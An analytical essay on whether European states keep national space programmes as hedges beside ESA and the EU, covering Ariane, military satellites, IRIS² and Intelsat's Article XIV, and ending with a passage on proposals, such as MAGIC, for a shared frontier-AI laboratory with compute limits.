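None of these missions is plainly a hedge against ESA, perhaps partly because the examples chosen are all civil. Science rarely involves the large, sudden losses that justify insurance. PRISMA's successor will be harder to judge than PRISMA, because it should start work by 2030, at about the same time as CHIME. It will probably still add something, since ASI promises a resolution finer than 10 metres, compared with PRISMA's 30.

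COSMO-SkyMed comes closest to a hedge against losing an ESA service. Italy is replacing the whole first generation of satellites, and ASI is modifying the system at the defence ministry's request, partly to avoid gaps in service. But for most of COSMO-SkyMed's life ESA could not offer a military service, so Italy had no such service to lose. If ESA's new Earth-observation scheme for security and resilience eventually gives the Italian forces equally sharp and prompt images, and Italy still pays for its own radar satellites, the case for calling COSMO-SkyMed a hedge will be much stronger.

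The test for IRIDE will come sooner, when Italy has to decide whether to replace the satellites with its own money. If it does, that will show it values them for more than the recovery funds they brought in. Its reasons may still be mixed, but if it cuts the constellation while Copernicus is working well, that would suggest IRIDE was never worth its full cost as a supplement.

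## National launchers and military satellites

Governments have the strongest reasons to keep national programmes as a hedge when it comes to rockets and military satellites. A country that cannot reach orbit cannot use the satellites it builds, and an army that loses its communications or its warning of a missile attack could lose far more than the satellites cost. Yet rockets also provide the best example of a state giving up a national programme for a European one.

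### How France gave up its launcher

Diamant, the French national launcher, grew out of test rockets that French engineers built while learning to make ballistic missiles. On 26 November 1965 it carried a small satellite called Astérix into orbit from Algeria, making France the third country, after the Soviet Union and the United States, to launch a satellite on its own rocket. Ten of Diamant's twelve launches up to 1975 reached orbit.

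Europa, ELDO's joint rocket from the same years, never put a satellite into orbit. Britain supplied the first stage, France the second and Germany the third. The British stage flew well on its own, but all four attempts to reach orbit between 1968 and 1971 failed. French engineers worked on both Europa and Diamant, so lack of skill probably doesn't explain the failures. Europa suffered from ELDO's divided management, while the French state ran Diamant as one project.

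Diamant was too small, though, to give France much protection if other countries refused to launch the communications satellites it wanted. Its last version could lift about 200 kg into low orbit, and those satellites were heavier and had to go 36,000 km up. The risk was real, since the United States attached conditions to launching the Franco-German satellite Symphonie. France needed a much bigger rocket and would have had to pay for it alone.

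CNES designed a launcher, and on 31 July 1973 the other European governments agreed to build it jointly. It became Ariane. The same bargain gave Britain its maritime satellite, Marots, and Germany Spacelab, a laboratory to fly inside the American space shuttle. France agreed to pay a little over 60% of Ariane's development and accepted most of the risk of cost overruns. France stopped flying its national satellite launcher, Diamant, in 1975, four years before Ariane's first launch, and has not built another since.

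France received a great deal in exchange. Its partners paid nearly 40% of the cost of Ariane, a French design that CNES managed. Most of the contracts went to French companies, and the rocket flew from French Guiana. For decades, CNES was the largest shareholder in Arianespace, which sold the launches. The first Ariane could send about 1.8 tonnes towards geostationary orbit, the high orbit that communications satellites use, which Diamant could not do. France could also launch its own military satellites on Ariane, beginning with the Helios 1A spy satellite in 1995.

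France also kept its nuclear missile programme, which employs many of the same kinds of engineers as a launcher programme. ArianeGroup, which builds Ariane today, also makes the missiles for French submarines. If ESA had abandoned Ariane, France would still have had much of the expertise to build a launcher, although doing so would have taken years and a lot of money. This resembles the cheaper kind of nuclear hedge, in which a state keeps the skills to build a weapon but doesn't build one.

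Ariane therefore supports the absorption view in one respect, since the shared programme absorbed a national one with a good record. But France gave up a rocket that was too small for its needs and got most of the control over one that was large enough. Italy later made a similar deal on a smaller scale, leading and mostly funding Vega, an ESA rocket for lighter satellites that first flew in 2012. A state with less influence over the shared launcher would have had much less reason to give up its own.

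### The launch gap

Between 2022 and 2024 the pool failed to give its members reliable access to space. Russia withdrew its Soyuz rockets from French Guiana in February 2022, after it invaded Ukraine. The new Vega-C failed on its second flight that December and did not fly again for two years. Ariane 6 was due to replace Ariane 5 in 2020 but did not fly until July 2024. The last Ariane 5 had flown in July 2023, so Europe had no heavy rocket for a year.

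No member had a national launcher as a backup, and most of the urgent satellites went to the American company SpaceX. ESA used it for the Euclid space telescope, and the EU for four Galileo navigation satellites. Germany launched its three SARah radar reconnaissance satellites with SpaceX in 2022 and 2023, but it had chosen the company years earlier, so the gap does not explain that decision. France held back its third CSO spy satellite, originally due to fly on a Soyuz, until an Ariane 6 launched it in March 2025. France could tolerate the delay because it already had two CSO satellites in orbit, and it evidently preferred waiting to handing a spy satellite to a foreign launch company.

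Most of the German, French and Italian backing for new national rockets began before this experience, so the experience cannot have prompted it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The German Space Agency awards €11 million to Isar Aerospace in its contest for small rockets |
| October 2021 | President Emmanuel Macron promises a reusable French small launcher by 2026 |
| February 2022 | Russia withdraws Soyuz |
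| April 2022 | Rocket Factory Augsburg wins the second German award |
| December 2022 | Vega-C fails |
| 2023 | Italy uses recovery money for a new engine and a demonstrator rocket at Avio, the maker of Vega |
| July 2023 | Ariane 5 flies for the last time |
| March 2024 | France selects four small-launcher companies for support |
| July 2024 | Ariane 6 flies for the first time |

Germany and France had both committed before Russia withdrew, and Italy's money came from a 2021 recovery plan. The original motive was probably industrial, because small satellites were becoming common and private companies wanted to launch them. Governments then had a better argument for spending more because of the launch gap that followed.

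Small rockets could not have closed the gap in any case. Isar's Spectrum is expected to lift about a tonne into low orbit, while a CSO satellite weighs about three and a half tonnes. Spectrum's first flight, in March 2025, lasted about half a minute. Small rockets are a more plausible backup for launching the fleets of light satellites that armed forces now want, because a government could replace those satellites a few at a time.

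Much of this national effort has since moved into ESA. At a meeting in Seville in November 2023, ministers agreed to subsidise Ariane 6 by up to €340 million a year and Vega-C by about €21 million, and to hold a European competition for new launchers. France, Italy and Germany each got something they wanted, much as governments had in 1973. Two years later that competition, the European Launcher Challenge, received more than €900 million, twice what ESA had proposed, according to AFP's *Europe secures record space budget to boost independence* (2025). Governments mostly backed companies in their own countries, so ESA's common budget is again funding national ambitions.

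### What "peaceful purposes" left to the states

The Convention commits ESA to "exclusively peaceful purposes" but does not define the phrase. A strict reading excludes anything an army uses, while a looser one excludes only aggression and would allow a satellite that watches a border. ESA kept its own programmes civil for decades, though it also developed the EU's Galileo satellites, which carry an encrypted signal for governments and their armed forces.

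Governments would probably have kept reconnaissance national whatever the treaty said. A request for pictures of a particular airfield reveals what a government is worried about, and few governments would want to submit such requests to a council of 23 states.

France started first, with its Syracuse system, which has provided military communications since 1984. French ministers had seen in the Gulf War of 1991 how much they depended on American intelligence, and since 1995 the Helios satellites have given France its own reconnaissance images. France has since added the CSO satellites and, in 2021, three CERES satellites that intercept radio and radar signals. Germany had a similar experience in the Kosovo war of 1999 and ordered five SAR-Lupe radar satellites, which it launched between 2006 and 2008. Airbus has supplied German military communications satellites since 2009 and won a €2.1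 billion contract in 2024 for the next generation, SATCOMBw 3 (Airbus, 2024).

In Schwerin in 2002, France and Germany agreed to exchange Helios pictures for images from SAR-Lupe, whose radar works at night and through cloud. Germany later helped to pay for the third CSO satellite. Italy made a similar exchange using COSMO-SkyMed. Each country avoided building a second type of satellite and still owned the one it had built, so if the arrangement broke down it would lose its partner's images but keep its own. A country that left a jointly owned system would be in a worse position.

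These early systems were hedges against dependence on the United States. ESA offered its members no military services, so they had little reason to hedge against its failure.

### Germany's €35 billion and France's €4.2 billion

On 25 September 2025 the German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, announced spending of about €35 billion on military space by 2030. Alta Grove's *German defense minister says space investment will total $41 billion* reports that Pistorius did not say how much would go to ESA or EU programmes. His reasons mainly concerned Russia and China. He said that two Russian satellites were tracking two Intelsat satellites that the German forces also use, and that 39 Chinese and Russian reconnaissance satellites were passing over his audience as he spoke. He also wanted Germany to catch up on what it had neglected.

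The €35 billion plan comes to about €7 billion a year, nearly three times Germany's civil space budget. The €5.1 billion Germany pledged to ESA in Bremen comes to between €1 billion and €1.7 billion a year. The defence ministry's share of that pledge is €292 million, less than 1% of the plan's total.

| German project | Purpose | Reported cost | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOCK 1 | About 40 radar reconnaissance satellites | €1.7 billion | In production |
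| SPOCK 2 | About 1,000 more reconnaissance satellites | Not announced | Companies bidding |
| SATCOMBw 4 | Military communications from low orbit | €15 billion, with tax and ten years' operation | Planned |
| Missile warning | Detecting launches of ballistic missiles | Part of an extra €3 billion | In the amended 2027 budget |
| December package | Inspector satellites and anti-satellite weapons | €6.7 billion | Awaiting parliament |

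Some of these sums may overlap, and several run well past 2030, but they still make it likely that most of the €35 billion will go to German systems. If all of it did, the national share of German public space spending would rise from the 41% calculated earlier for 2024 to about 86%. If half went to ESA and the EU instead, the share would be about 48%.

SPOCK 1 is the most advanced project. Großwald's *Signal No. 23 · Satellite duplication, factory conversion* (2026), a defence newsletter, reports that Germany awarded the contract in December 2025 without an open tender, under a law meant to speed up military buying. The contract went to a joint venture of the German arms company Rheinmetall and ICEYE, a Finnish maker of radar satellites. ntv's *Rheinmetall stellt Satelliten her* (2026) reports that by October 2026 Rheinmetall had started series production and the German forces had secured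 exclusive rights to the images. ESA has to satisfy many governments and would have struggled to match that speed.

The December package is furthest from anything ESA could do. hartpunkt's *Verteidigungsministerium plant Weltraumpaket mit Offensivfähigkeiten* (2026), citing three German news organisations, reports that the government wants to start the projects before the end of the year and that they include offensive capabilities. Großwald's *Signal No. 202 · Bundeswehr space package* (2026) reports that the ministry's papers suggest DLR would place the contracts. DLR also manages Germany's payments to ESA, which has a peaceful purpose, so the same organisation may handle those payments and buy Germany's anti-satellite weapons.

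France is adding a smaller sum than Germany to a larger existing capability. De Selding reports in *France to add $4.9 billion to its 2026-2030 military space budget* that Macron found €4.2 billion for military space up to 2030, a 70% increase on the €6 billion already in the military programme law for 2024–2030. Macron also promised more than €16 billion for civil space between 2026 and 2030. French military space spending will therefore be roughly half of civil spending, whereas in Germany it should be far larger than the civil budget. France has stressed autonomy for much longer than Germany, so the difference probably comes more from Germany's late start than from greater distrust.

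### Warning of missile attacks

An early-warning satellite carries infrared sensors that detect the hot exhaust of a missile in the first minutes after launch. This gives air defences more time than ground radar, which cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon. Within NATO, only the United States operates such satellites. France tested the technique with two small satellites between 2009 and 2011 but did not build a working system.

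In October 2025 the French and German defence ministers signed a letter of intent for JEWEL (Joint Early Warning for a European Lookout), which would combine satellites with ground radars. It is a bilateral project outside ESA, although other European countries may join. Germany is also planning its own early-warning satellite system. *Bundeswehr plant drei Milliarden Euro für Satelliten-gestütztes Raketenwarnsystem* (Wiegold, 2026) puts the cost at about €3 billion and says that Germany wants to reduce Europe's dependence on the United States. The German system could become the space part of JEWEL or duplicate it.

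The €3 billion probably covers more than missile warning. In the budget document that Wiegold quotes, the finance ministry attributes the increase to a network of space sensors and weapons, reserved launch services, and the operation of the warning satellites. Großwald's *Germany's 2027 Budget Adds About EUR 3 Billion to 2040* (2026) describes the sum more cautiously, as extra commitments for space services that include missile warning. The reserved launches suggest that the German forces do not want to wait for a rocket as France did with CSO-3.

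Missile warning is the clearest hedge among these projects, and it guards against the United States withholding its own warning data. If American warning were certain to arrive, a German copy would add fairly little. Wiegold notes that it is unclear whether the United States temporarily stopped giving Ukraine data on Russian launches in October 2026. Even the suspicion would raise a German planner's estimate of *p*, the chance of losing American warning when it is needed. If *p* were 5%, a €3 billion system would be worth having if it prevented a loss of more than €60 billion, and a missile war could easily cost more than that. Germany also says the system will be open to allies, so a national hedge may end up serving other members of the alliance.

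### Whether SATCOMBw 4 duplicates IRIS²

IRIS², the EU's secure communications network, is the shared programme that a German system comes closest to duplicating. It will cost about €10.6 billion, and the original plan was for 272 satellites in low orbit and 18 in medium orbit, starting in 2029. In December 2024 the European Commission awarded the contract to a group of commercial satellite operators, who share the cost and will also carry private traffic.

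SATCOMBw 4 would also be a network in low orbit, but only for the German forces. It was still a concept in October 2025, when the head of German Space Command, Michael Traut, discussed it with Rozouvan in *Special Report*. In March, Reuters (2026) reported a plan for 100 satellites costing €10 billion. By July, Forrester (2026) gave the number as about 200 in *German army to order 1,200 satellites*. In late November, Telecompaper's *German armed forces plan satellite constellation in low Earth orbit* put it at 600, citing the newspaper Handelsblatt. *Bericht* (2026), a German news item from the same week, gives a cost of €15 billion, but this includes tax and ten years of operation, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier €10 billion.

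Rheinmetall and the satellite maker OHB formed a joint venture and submitted a bid (Rheinmetall, 2026), and Airbus, previously their rival, agreed to work with them. heise online's *SATCOMBw* calls the project the largest space contract in German history, but the late-November reports still describe a plan and mention no signed contract.

German officials deny that the network would duplicate IRIS², and a government spokesperson told Reuters that its requirements were "entirely different". The claim has some merit. According to Großwald, the German network is meant to link tanks, drones, ships and soldiers in real time, and in particular to serve the German brigade in Lithuania. OHB's chief executive, Marco Fuchs, argued that a military cannot rent a service it really needs from private companies and wait to see on what terms. OHB would profit from the German network, but his point about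 guaranteed access is sound, because Germany would have to compete with other governments for IRIS² capacity if it ran short during a crisis.

The two systems still overlap. Both would carry encrypted military traffic from low orbit with little delay, so if both work, German forces will have two networks that do much the same thing. Airbus signed a contract in September 2026 for the first 66 military satellites of IRIS², due in 2029, according to Großwald's *IRIS² Low-Orbit Segment Goes to Contract* (2026).

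A national network is especially wasteful in low orbit, because a satellite 1,000 km up is above the horizon for only about 7% of the Earth's surface. If 100 satellites were spread evenly at that height, German troops in Lithuania would have about seven above the horizon at any moment, and with 600 they would have about 41. The rest would be over oceans and other countries, where Germany has few troops but its partners may have many. A shared network could use that capacity, but most of it would sit idle in a national network unless Germany gave other countries access.

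Marie-Agnes Strack-Zimmermann, the German politician who chairs the European Parliament's defence committee, warned of "duplicate structures" and less effect for more money. Rüdiger Lucassen, defence spokesman of the far-right Alternative for Germany, replied that reserves are a sensible precaution when an enemy might destroy satellites. Both are partly right. A second network would help if Russia disabled the first, even if every European partner behaved perfectly. But that benefit depends on the two networks failing separately, and they share suppliers. OHB and Airbus work on both systems, and OHB has the order for the 18 medium-orbit IRIS² satellites (Bausch, 2026, *OHB has been awarded a contract worth nearly €1 billion*). A serious problem at either company could delay both networks.

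The argument that Germany can build faster has also weakened. In March Großwald thought that German constellations could be in orbit before the first IRIS² satellite. By September IRIS², unlike SATCOMBw 4, had contracts for satellites in both low and medium orbit, including the order to OHB from SES, the operator that had threatened to leave. IRIS² may still be delayed, and Space Intel Report reported in April 2026 that the French military did not expect to have it by 2030. The French planned to use OneWeb, a commercial network, in the meantime, and were also considering the German constellation.

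That is odd, because the French space minister, Philippe Baptiste, had insisted five months earlier that IRIS² was Europe's only sovereign and credible project. Space Intel Report reported his remark from the Bremen meeting. According to preliminary figures, Germany committed about €143 million there to ESA's programme for IRIS² technology, France €360 million and Spain €181.5 million. The EU's defence and space commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, was less worried about a German network, saying that more satellites would not be a big problem if the systems could work together.

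The two networks overlap a good deal in function but much less in who controls them. SATCOMBw 4 counts as a hedge because it protects a vital service by duplicating what the shared programme should provide. Germany is still part of IRIS² and remains its largest funder through the EU budget. But a German government with its own network may see less reason to pay for the military part of IRIS², which would make it less reliable for countries that have no alternative.

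### Dual-use work moves into ESA

While Germany was planning its own systems, ESA was moving into defence. European Resilience from Space, which ministers approved in Bremen, covers Earth observation, navigation and communications for civil and military users. AFP reports an estimated budget of €1.35 billion. Aschbacher told AFP that defence is always a matter of national sovereignty but that pooling and sharing satellites "also has a European dimension", for example by providing more frequent images.

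ESA's role is to develop the technology. The European Commission wants its own reconnaissance constellation but cannot pay for it before its next long-term budget begins in 2028, so ESA's members are funding the early work. The Commission and the EU's satellite centre would run the finished system, as Altagrove explains. ESA would therefore not operate a military service itself, which makes the new work easier to reconcile with the Convention.

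The pledges suggest how far members want to share reconnaissance. Poland pledged more to the first phase of this programme's Earth-observation scheme than Germany, France and Italy combined. Those three already have reconnaissance satellites, so they would gain less than Poland from a shared constellation. Sweden made a similar argument about shared technology work in 1971. In September 2026 ESA was still seeking more money for the EU's constellation, with a deadline of 30 November, according to Space Intel Report.

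### Outside threats and unreliable partners

Even if all their partners were perfectly reliable, Germany and France would probably still want satellites that inspect or defend against Russian ones, because an ally's loyalty does not stop a hostile satellite from approaching. They would also want more reconnaissance, since a brigade in Lithuania needs frequent images whoever supplies them. The December package and much of SPOCK therefore respond mainly to outside threats rather than doubts about partners, though Germany's insistence on exclusive rights to the SPOCK images suggests that it also worries about having to share.

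The threat from Russian missiles makes missile warning valuable. The United States already provides it, but doubts about Washington explain why Germany wants its own system. Those doubts also help to explain why Germany wants an alternative to Starlink, SpaceX's communications network, but not why the alternative should be German, since IRIS² would also reduce dependence on American companies.

The extra reason for SATCOMBw 4 has to be some doubt about the European programme. German officials and companies seem to doubt that IRIS² will be ready on time, meet military requirements and put German troops first. None appears to expect France or the EU to cut Germany off deliberately. Germany also sharply raised its pledge to ESA in the same autumn that it announced the €35 billion, as a government would if it needed more from space in general.

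## Intelsat's limits on its members' separate systems

ESA's members have never needed the agency's permission to build a satellite, so ESA's record cannot show what happens when a shared programme restricts its members. Intelsat, by contrast, restricted its members' use of other satellite systems. From 1964 to 2001, its member states jointly owned a network of satellites that carried telephone calls and television between continents. For most of that period, a member that wanted to use a different system had to consult the others first.

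### How a ban became a duty to consult

The United States led the creation of Intelsat. In 1962 Congress set up a private company, Comsat, to own the American share, and in August 1964 fourteen countries signed interim agreements. Comsat managed the network and at first held 61% of the votes, according to Hadar's *Coordination of a Separate Communications Satellite System Under the INTELSAT Agreements* (1991).

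American officials wanted a single global system, partly because they regarded satellite communication as a natural monopoly, a service that one supplier can provide more cheaply than several. At first the technology also favoured a single system. *Pirates or Pioneers in Orbit?* (Schwartz, 1986) recounts that the network might have needed 20 to 50 satellites in low orbits, and countries would have had to share the cost and co-ordinate their schedules. In 1965 Intelsat's first satellite, Early Bird, worked in geostationary orbit, where three satellites can serve almost the whole world. A group of countries could now realistically consider paying for its own system.

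The strictest limit on members dates from Intelsat's early years. According to Rein and Frank's *The Legal Commitment of the United States to the INTELSAT System* (1989), the United States essentially got every interim member to promise not to authorise a competing system. Schwartz adds that the restriction rested on verbal exchanges between the negotiators.

In the 1969–1971 negotiations for a permanent agreement, the United States wanted members to promise in writing that they would use only Intelsat's satellites for international public services. It also wanted Intelsat's Board of Governors, where votes depended on how much each member used the network, to have binding authority over separate systems. France led a group of countries that wanted to be free to build regional systems. They thought too many of Intelsat's contracts went to American companies and that a monopoly would limit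 their sovereignty over communications. The United States had weakened its own case by planning separate satellites for its domestic traffic. The two sides compromised on Article XIV of the permanent agreement, which came into force in February 1973.

### What members owed under Article XIV

Paragraph (a) of the article required members to act consistently with the agreement's preamble, which set the aim of a single global system. Later paragraphs still allowed separate systems, but members' duties depended on each system's purpose.

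| Paragraph | Separate system | Who examined it | What they examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| (c) | Domestic telephone, television and data services | Board of Governors | Technical compatibility |
| (d) | International public services, including regional ones | Assembly of Parties, advised by the Board | Technical compatibility, significant economic harm and direct links between members |
| (e) | Specialised services, such as weather observation and broadcasting direct to homes | Assembly of Parties, advised by the Board | Technical compatibility |
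| (g) | Military satellites | Nobody | Nothing |

The technical test was about interference, because useful radio frequencies and orbital positions are limited and a badly placed satellite can drown out its neighbour's signals. The test of direct links, which Japan proposed, protected each member's ability to reach every other member through Intelsat. A regional system would have failed this test if, for example, its users had to send their calls through it first to reach the rest of the world.

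Members had to consult Intelsat before they established, acquired or used a separate system, and under paragraph (f) Intelsat had six months to respond. But the article set no deadline for starting the consultation. In 1984 Intelsat's Director General argued that a member should start no later than when it was preparing to invite bids from manufacturers, because after that the member could hardly change the design. ESA's Annex IV avoids this problem by setting a deadline for notice.

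### "Significant economic harm"

Intelsat charged every member the same price for the same type of service, whether a route was busy or almost empty. A competitor that took only the busy routes could therefore raise costs for countries that never used it. Suppose the network costs $100 million a year and has 10,000 circuits in use, so each costs $10,000. If a separate system takes 1,000 of them and Intelsat's costs stay the same, the price of each remaining circuit rises to about $11,100.

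The treaty did not specify how large such an increase had to be to count as significant. The United States wanted to forbid any economic harm, while many other countries wanted to forbid only "substantial" harm. New Zealand suggested "significant" as a compromise, and the negotiators accepted the word without defining it. Intelsat's procedures from 1977 required its staff to estimate the effect on costs, charges, planning and members' investments, but set no threshold.

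The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American regulator, gave its own definition of significant harm in a 1985 order, extracts of which have been published by JAXA, the Japanese space agency. It considered harm significant only if Intelsat could no longer expect to earn as much on its capital as a risk-free investment would pay. Suppose safe bonds pay 8% and investments as risky as Intelsat pay 12%. If competition cut Intelsat's return to 10%, the harm would not be significant, but at 7% it would be. By then Intelsat would have been struggling to raise money for new satellites, so the standard was very generous to competitors.

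Intelsat commissioned the consultants Walter Hinchman Associates to study its decisions. In 1984 they reported that they had found no consistent interpretation of the phrase and could not suggest a definite threshold. Intelsat's staff later used a rough guide under which a system was probably acceptable if it took less than 5% of projected revenue and all separate systems together took less than 10%.

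### Whether a finding bound anyone

For an international system, the Board's role was "the tendering of advice", in the words of the United Nations edition of the agreement. The Assembly of Parties, in which each state had one vote, made its findings by a two-thirds majority and issued them as recommendations.

Katkin (2005), in *Communication Breakdown?*, calls this a veto but thinks Intelsat probably had no way to enforce it against a determined member. Hadar concludes from the text and its negotiating history that the findings were not legally binding. Intelsat's own lawyers agreed but argued that a member had to consider a finding in good faith and explain any decision to ignore it. The American government said it would not be bound by an adverse finding if it believed it had met its obligations.

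A member could still break the treaty by failing to consult, consulting too late or withdrawing halfway through. Other members could then take it to binding arbitration, and in an extreme case the Assembly could expel it. The threat of expulsion was not very credible against the United States, because Intelsat would have lost its largest user.

### Symphonie and the American launch conditions

The United States had a much stronger means of protecting Intelsat than Article XIV, because in the early 1970s no other Western country could launch a large communications satellite. France and Germany had agreed in 1967 to build an experimental communications satellite called Symphonie, which they intended to launch on Europa II. When that rocket failed, they had to turn to NASA. The United States agreed to launch Symphonie on condition that its owners used it only for experiments and not to sell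 commercial services. NASA launched one Symphonie satellite in December 1974 and a second in August 1975.

Intelsat itself was more lenient. In February 1974 its Board decided that experimental satellites did not have to go through Article XIV, though it asked their owners to check voluntarily for interference. Hadar's account implies that France and Germany would have had to consult the other members if they later wanted to carry commercial traffic, but that the members' finding would not have bound them. The American launch terms ruled out commercial traffic from the start.

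The United States had explicitly linked its launches to Intelsat in October 1972, when President Richard Nixon's administration offered to launch other countries' satellites for peaceful purposes. It promised to launch international communications satellites if Intelsat had made a favourable recommendation. Without one, the United States would still launch a system it had supported within Intelsat, but it would decide on any other system case by case. Although Intelsat's recommendations were not binding, the lack of a favourable one could therefore prevent a launch.

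France already had the Diamant rocket, and the other governments agreed to develop Ariane in 1973, more than a year before Symphonie flew. This timing counts against the strongest version of the claim, often made in French accounts of Ariane, that Symphonie convinced Europe to build its own large rocket. However, the governments already knew roughly what to expect from the United States. In September 1970, Théo Lefèvre had led a European delegation to Washington to ask whether the United States would launch Europe's satellites, and the Americans would not promise unconditionally to launch those that might compete with Intelsat.

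A comparison with Germany weakens the claim further. Germany was an equal partner in Symphonie and accepted the same conditions, yet it was much less interested in a European rocket. Its priority in the 1973 bargain was Spacelab, a joint project with NASA, and it paid only about a fifth of Ariane's development costs. The United States also did launch Symphonie, on terms that matched the satellite's description as experimental.

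The launch conditions most likely strengthened France's existing wish for independence and gave French ministers a good argument to use on less enthusiastic governments. We can't tell from the order of events how much that argument counted when ministers met in 1973, since they were also bargaining over Spacelab and Marots. But restricting a partner through a supplier is clearly risky, because a partner that can afford to may replace the supplier. Ariane launched Europe's first regional communications satellite in 1983, and the satellite's owners did not need American permission.

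### The record of the consultations

By 1984, members had consulted Intelsat under Article XIV about six separate international systems, according to Schwartz, and Intelsat did not find that any of them would cause significant economic harm. Hadar counts 388 consultations of all kinds in 1980–1989, many more than the number of separate systems, because members consulted again when they extended a service, replaced a satellite or added a country. Up to 1991, Intelsat made only one adverse finding on economic harm.

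Some of the approvals are easy to understand because the systems would take little business from Intelsat. Arabsat, the Arab countries' regional system, expected to take about $9 million of Intelsat's projected $3.3 billion in revenue for 1983–1989. Indonesia's Palapa satellites would link remote places that were unlikely to use Intelsat much anyway.

The European Communications Satellite system (ECS) was a harder case. In 1979 its sponsors described it as a subsidised addition to Europe's telephone cables. They said it would cost Intelsat about half a million dollars in television revenue in 1983. In 1982 they wanted to expand the system, which by then looked commercially viable on its own. Intelsat's Director General declined to advise that the expansion would cause no significant harm. The European members pressed hard for approval, and the Assembly granted it.

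Each system also looked small when Intelsat examined it alone. In 1980 Algeria asked to use Intersputnik, the Soviet-led network, for some telephone and television traffic. The Director General warned that a series of such cases could do serious damage even if each did little harm, but Intelsat approved the request. In 1987 Intelsat considered Astra, a Luxembourg television satellite. The systems it had already cleared were expected to take 3.6% of its revenue. Astra was expected to take another 3.1%, and more than a quarter of Intelsat's projected television revenue. The total of 6.7% was still below the rough limit of 10%, so the Director General recommended approval.

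Article XIV had more effect on engineering than on competition. Arabsat and Palapa-B both needed special measures to prevent interference, and Germany agreed to reduce stray signals from a television satellite. These changes usually also protected the separate system, which helps explain why members accepted them.

The article may have restrained members more than the approvals suggest. A government that expected a refusal could drop or redesign its plan before asking, and no refusal would be recorded. The private American systems of the 1980s are a visible example of redesign.

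### The United States changes sides

Intelsat's most effective protection in its early decades came from American regulation. Rein and Frank describe how the FCC required American telephone companies to activate one Intelsat circuit for each undersea cable circuit they wanted to use. As late as 1981, the State Department advised the FCC to allow international services on other satellites only where Intelsat could not provide them or where using Intelsat would be clearly uneconomical or impractical.

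In 1983 and 1984 five American companies, including Orion and Pan American Satellite (PanAmSat), applied to run their own international satellites. President Ronald Reagan decided in November 1984 that such systems were in the national interest. Two months later Intelsat adopted a resolution urging members not to take part in separate systems between the United States and Europe. Katkin reports that all 109 members except the United States supported it. The FCC still conditionally approved the first private systems in July 1985.

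American interests had changed. The country needed more international capacity, and the Reagan administration favoured competition in general. Comsat's share of the votes had also fallen from 61% to 24% by the time Hadar wrote, and Hadar gives declining American control over Intelsat as one reason for the new policy. A state that dominates a pool has more reason to want everyone to use it than a state that is only the largest of many members.

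The Reagan administration made one important concession to Article XIV by barring the private systems from connecting to the public telephone network, to avoid significant economic harm to Intelsat. The systems could carry television or a company's internal calls, but not ordinary telephone service, which made up 90% of the voice circuits expected in 1988 to the 18 countries the FCC considered. The restriction therefore protected most of Intelsat's core business from competition.

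PanAmSat's plan to serve the United States and Peru went through consultation under Article XIV in 1987. Intelsat's Board estimated that PanAmSat might take up to 0.9% of Intelsat's revenue, and recommended approval. PanAmSat launched its first satellite on an Ariane rocket in June 1988. Each additional member country that wanted to use the satellite also had to consult Intelsat, and about twenty had done so by late 1990. The process required a lot of paperwork but stopped nobody. National telephone monopolies were probably a greater obstacle. Many owned part of Intelsat, and in some countries they also controlled the licences that a competitor needed.

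The Board made its only adverse finding in June 1989, when it found that Orion's planned service across the Atlantic would cause significant economic harm. The American and British members had asked for a consultation less than a year earlier. They disagreed with the finding, but promised to keep Orion off the public telephone network and to limit it to the capacity they had already proposed, equivalent to 33 standard transponders (the relay units on a satellite). Orion launched its first satellite in 1994. In 1990 Intelsat decided that it would normally treat a system as harmless if it had no connection to the public telephone network and used no more than 30 transponders, a limit it based on Orion.

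By 1999 Intelsat owned fewer than 20 of the more than 200 commercial communications satellites in geostationary orbit. Undersea fibre-optic cables had taken even more of its traffic than rival satellites had. In 1996, excluding traffic with Canada and Mexico, cables carried three times as many ordinary telephone calls to and from the United States as satellites did. Article XIV covered only satellites, so members could invest in a cable without consulting Intelsat. The member states turned Intelsat's satellite business into a private company in 2001, and private investors bought it in 2005.

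### How much one case can support

Intelsat's history suggests that a duty to consult, without a veto, does little to stop a member determined to build its own system. The evidence is fairly strong, because it comes from many consultations over nearly two decades and from governments as different as Algeria's and Britain's. It would be stronger if the members had cared more about preventing separate systems, but many had or wanted their own, so they had little reason to set a precedent by refusing someone else's.

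There is much less evidence about restrictions enforced through a supplier. It comes mainly from one satellite and two governments, and only France responded by leading the development of a new rocket. France had a missile industry and partners willing to share the cost. A country without those advantages might have accepted the American terms indefinitely, and even France had no real alternative for about a decade. A supplier that controls something scarce can therefore hold back a separate programme for years, but only while it wants to, and by the mid-1980s the United States was itself licensing Intelsat's competitors.

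Article XIV protected the revenue of Intelsat's members, which limits how far it can be compared with rules in other shared programmes. Members could tolerate losing some revenue to a separate satellite system while they argued about how much was too much. If one member's system could have endangered all the others, they might have insisted on a binding rule and tried harder to enforce it.

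## Proposals to ban or allow national frontier AI beside a shared project

Proposals for a shared AI project differ on whether its members could keep building frontier AI themselves. The strictest would make all such work illegal everywhere, and the loosest would not restrict national projects.

Plans that set a limit usually set it in FLOP, the arithmetic operations used to train a model. Very large training runs need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so inspectors have a good chance of finding them. Nobody can measure a model's future abilities as reliably before training.

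### A single laboratory for the whole world

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed the strictest ban. Their consortium would be "the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI". Governments that signed the treaty would make cloud-computing companies block any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP outside the consortium. OpenAI had already used an estimated 2×10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, twenty times the limit, so the ban would have stopped work already under way. The signatories would check one another's enforcement. Later they would track advanced chips and refuse to export them to states that stayed out or broke the rules.

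The case for a single laboratory is that a model can gain dangerous abilities during training, so testing only the finished model would be too late. MAGIC would start with models no more capable than existing ones, look for safer designs, and scale those up only after showing that they were safe. *Taking control* (2023) combines the same consortium with a worldwide cap on computation, so that the consortium's researchers would not have to race anyone.

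The ban would stop national frontier projects but allow national work on narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud. Hausenloy and colleagues want many countries to join it but few to take part in the most sensitive research, because wider access makes leaks more likely. A member that feared being served last would therefore have to give up its own frontier programme and depend on a laboratory that might not let its scientists in. In return, it would get a share of the benefits, starting with scientific discoveries, and some assurance that other countries had stopped too.

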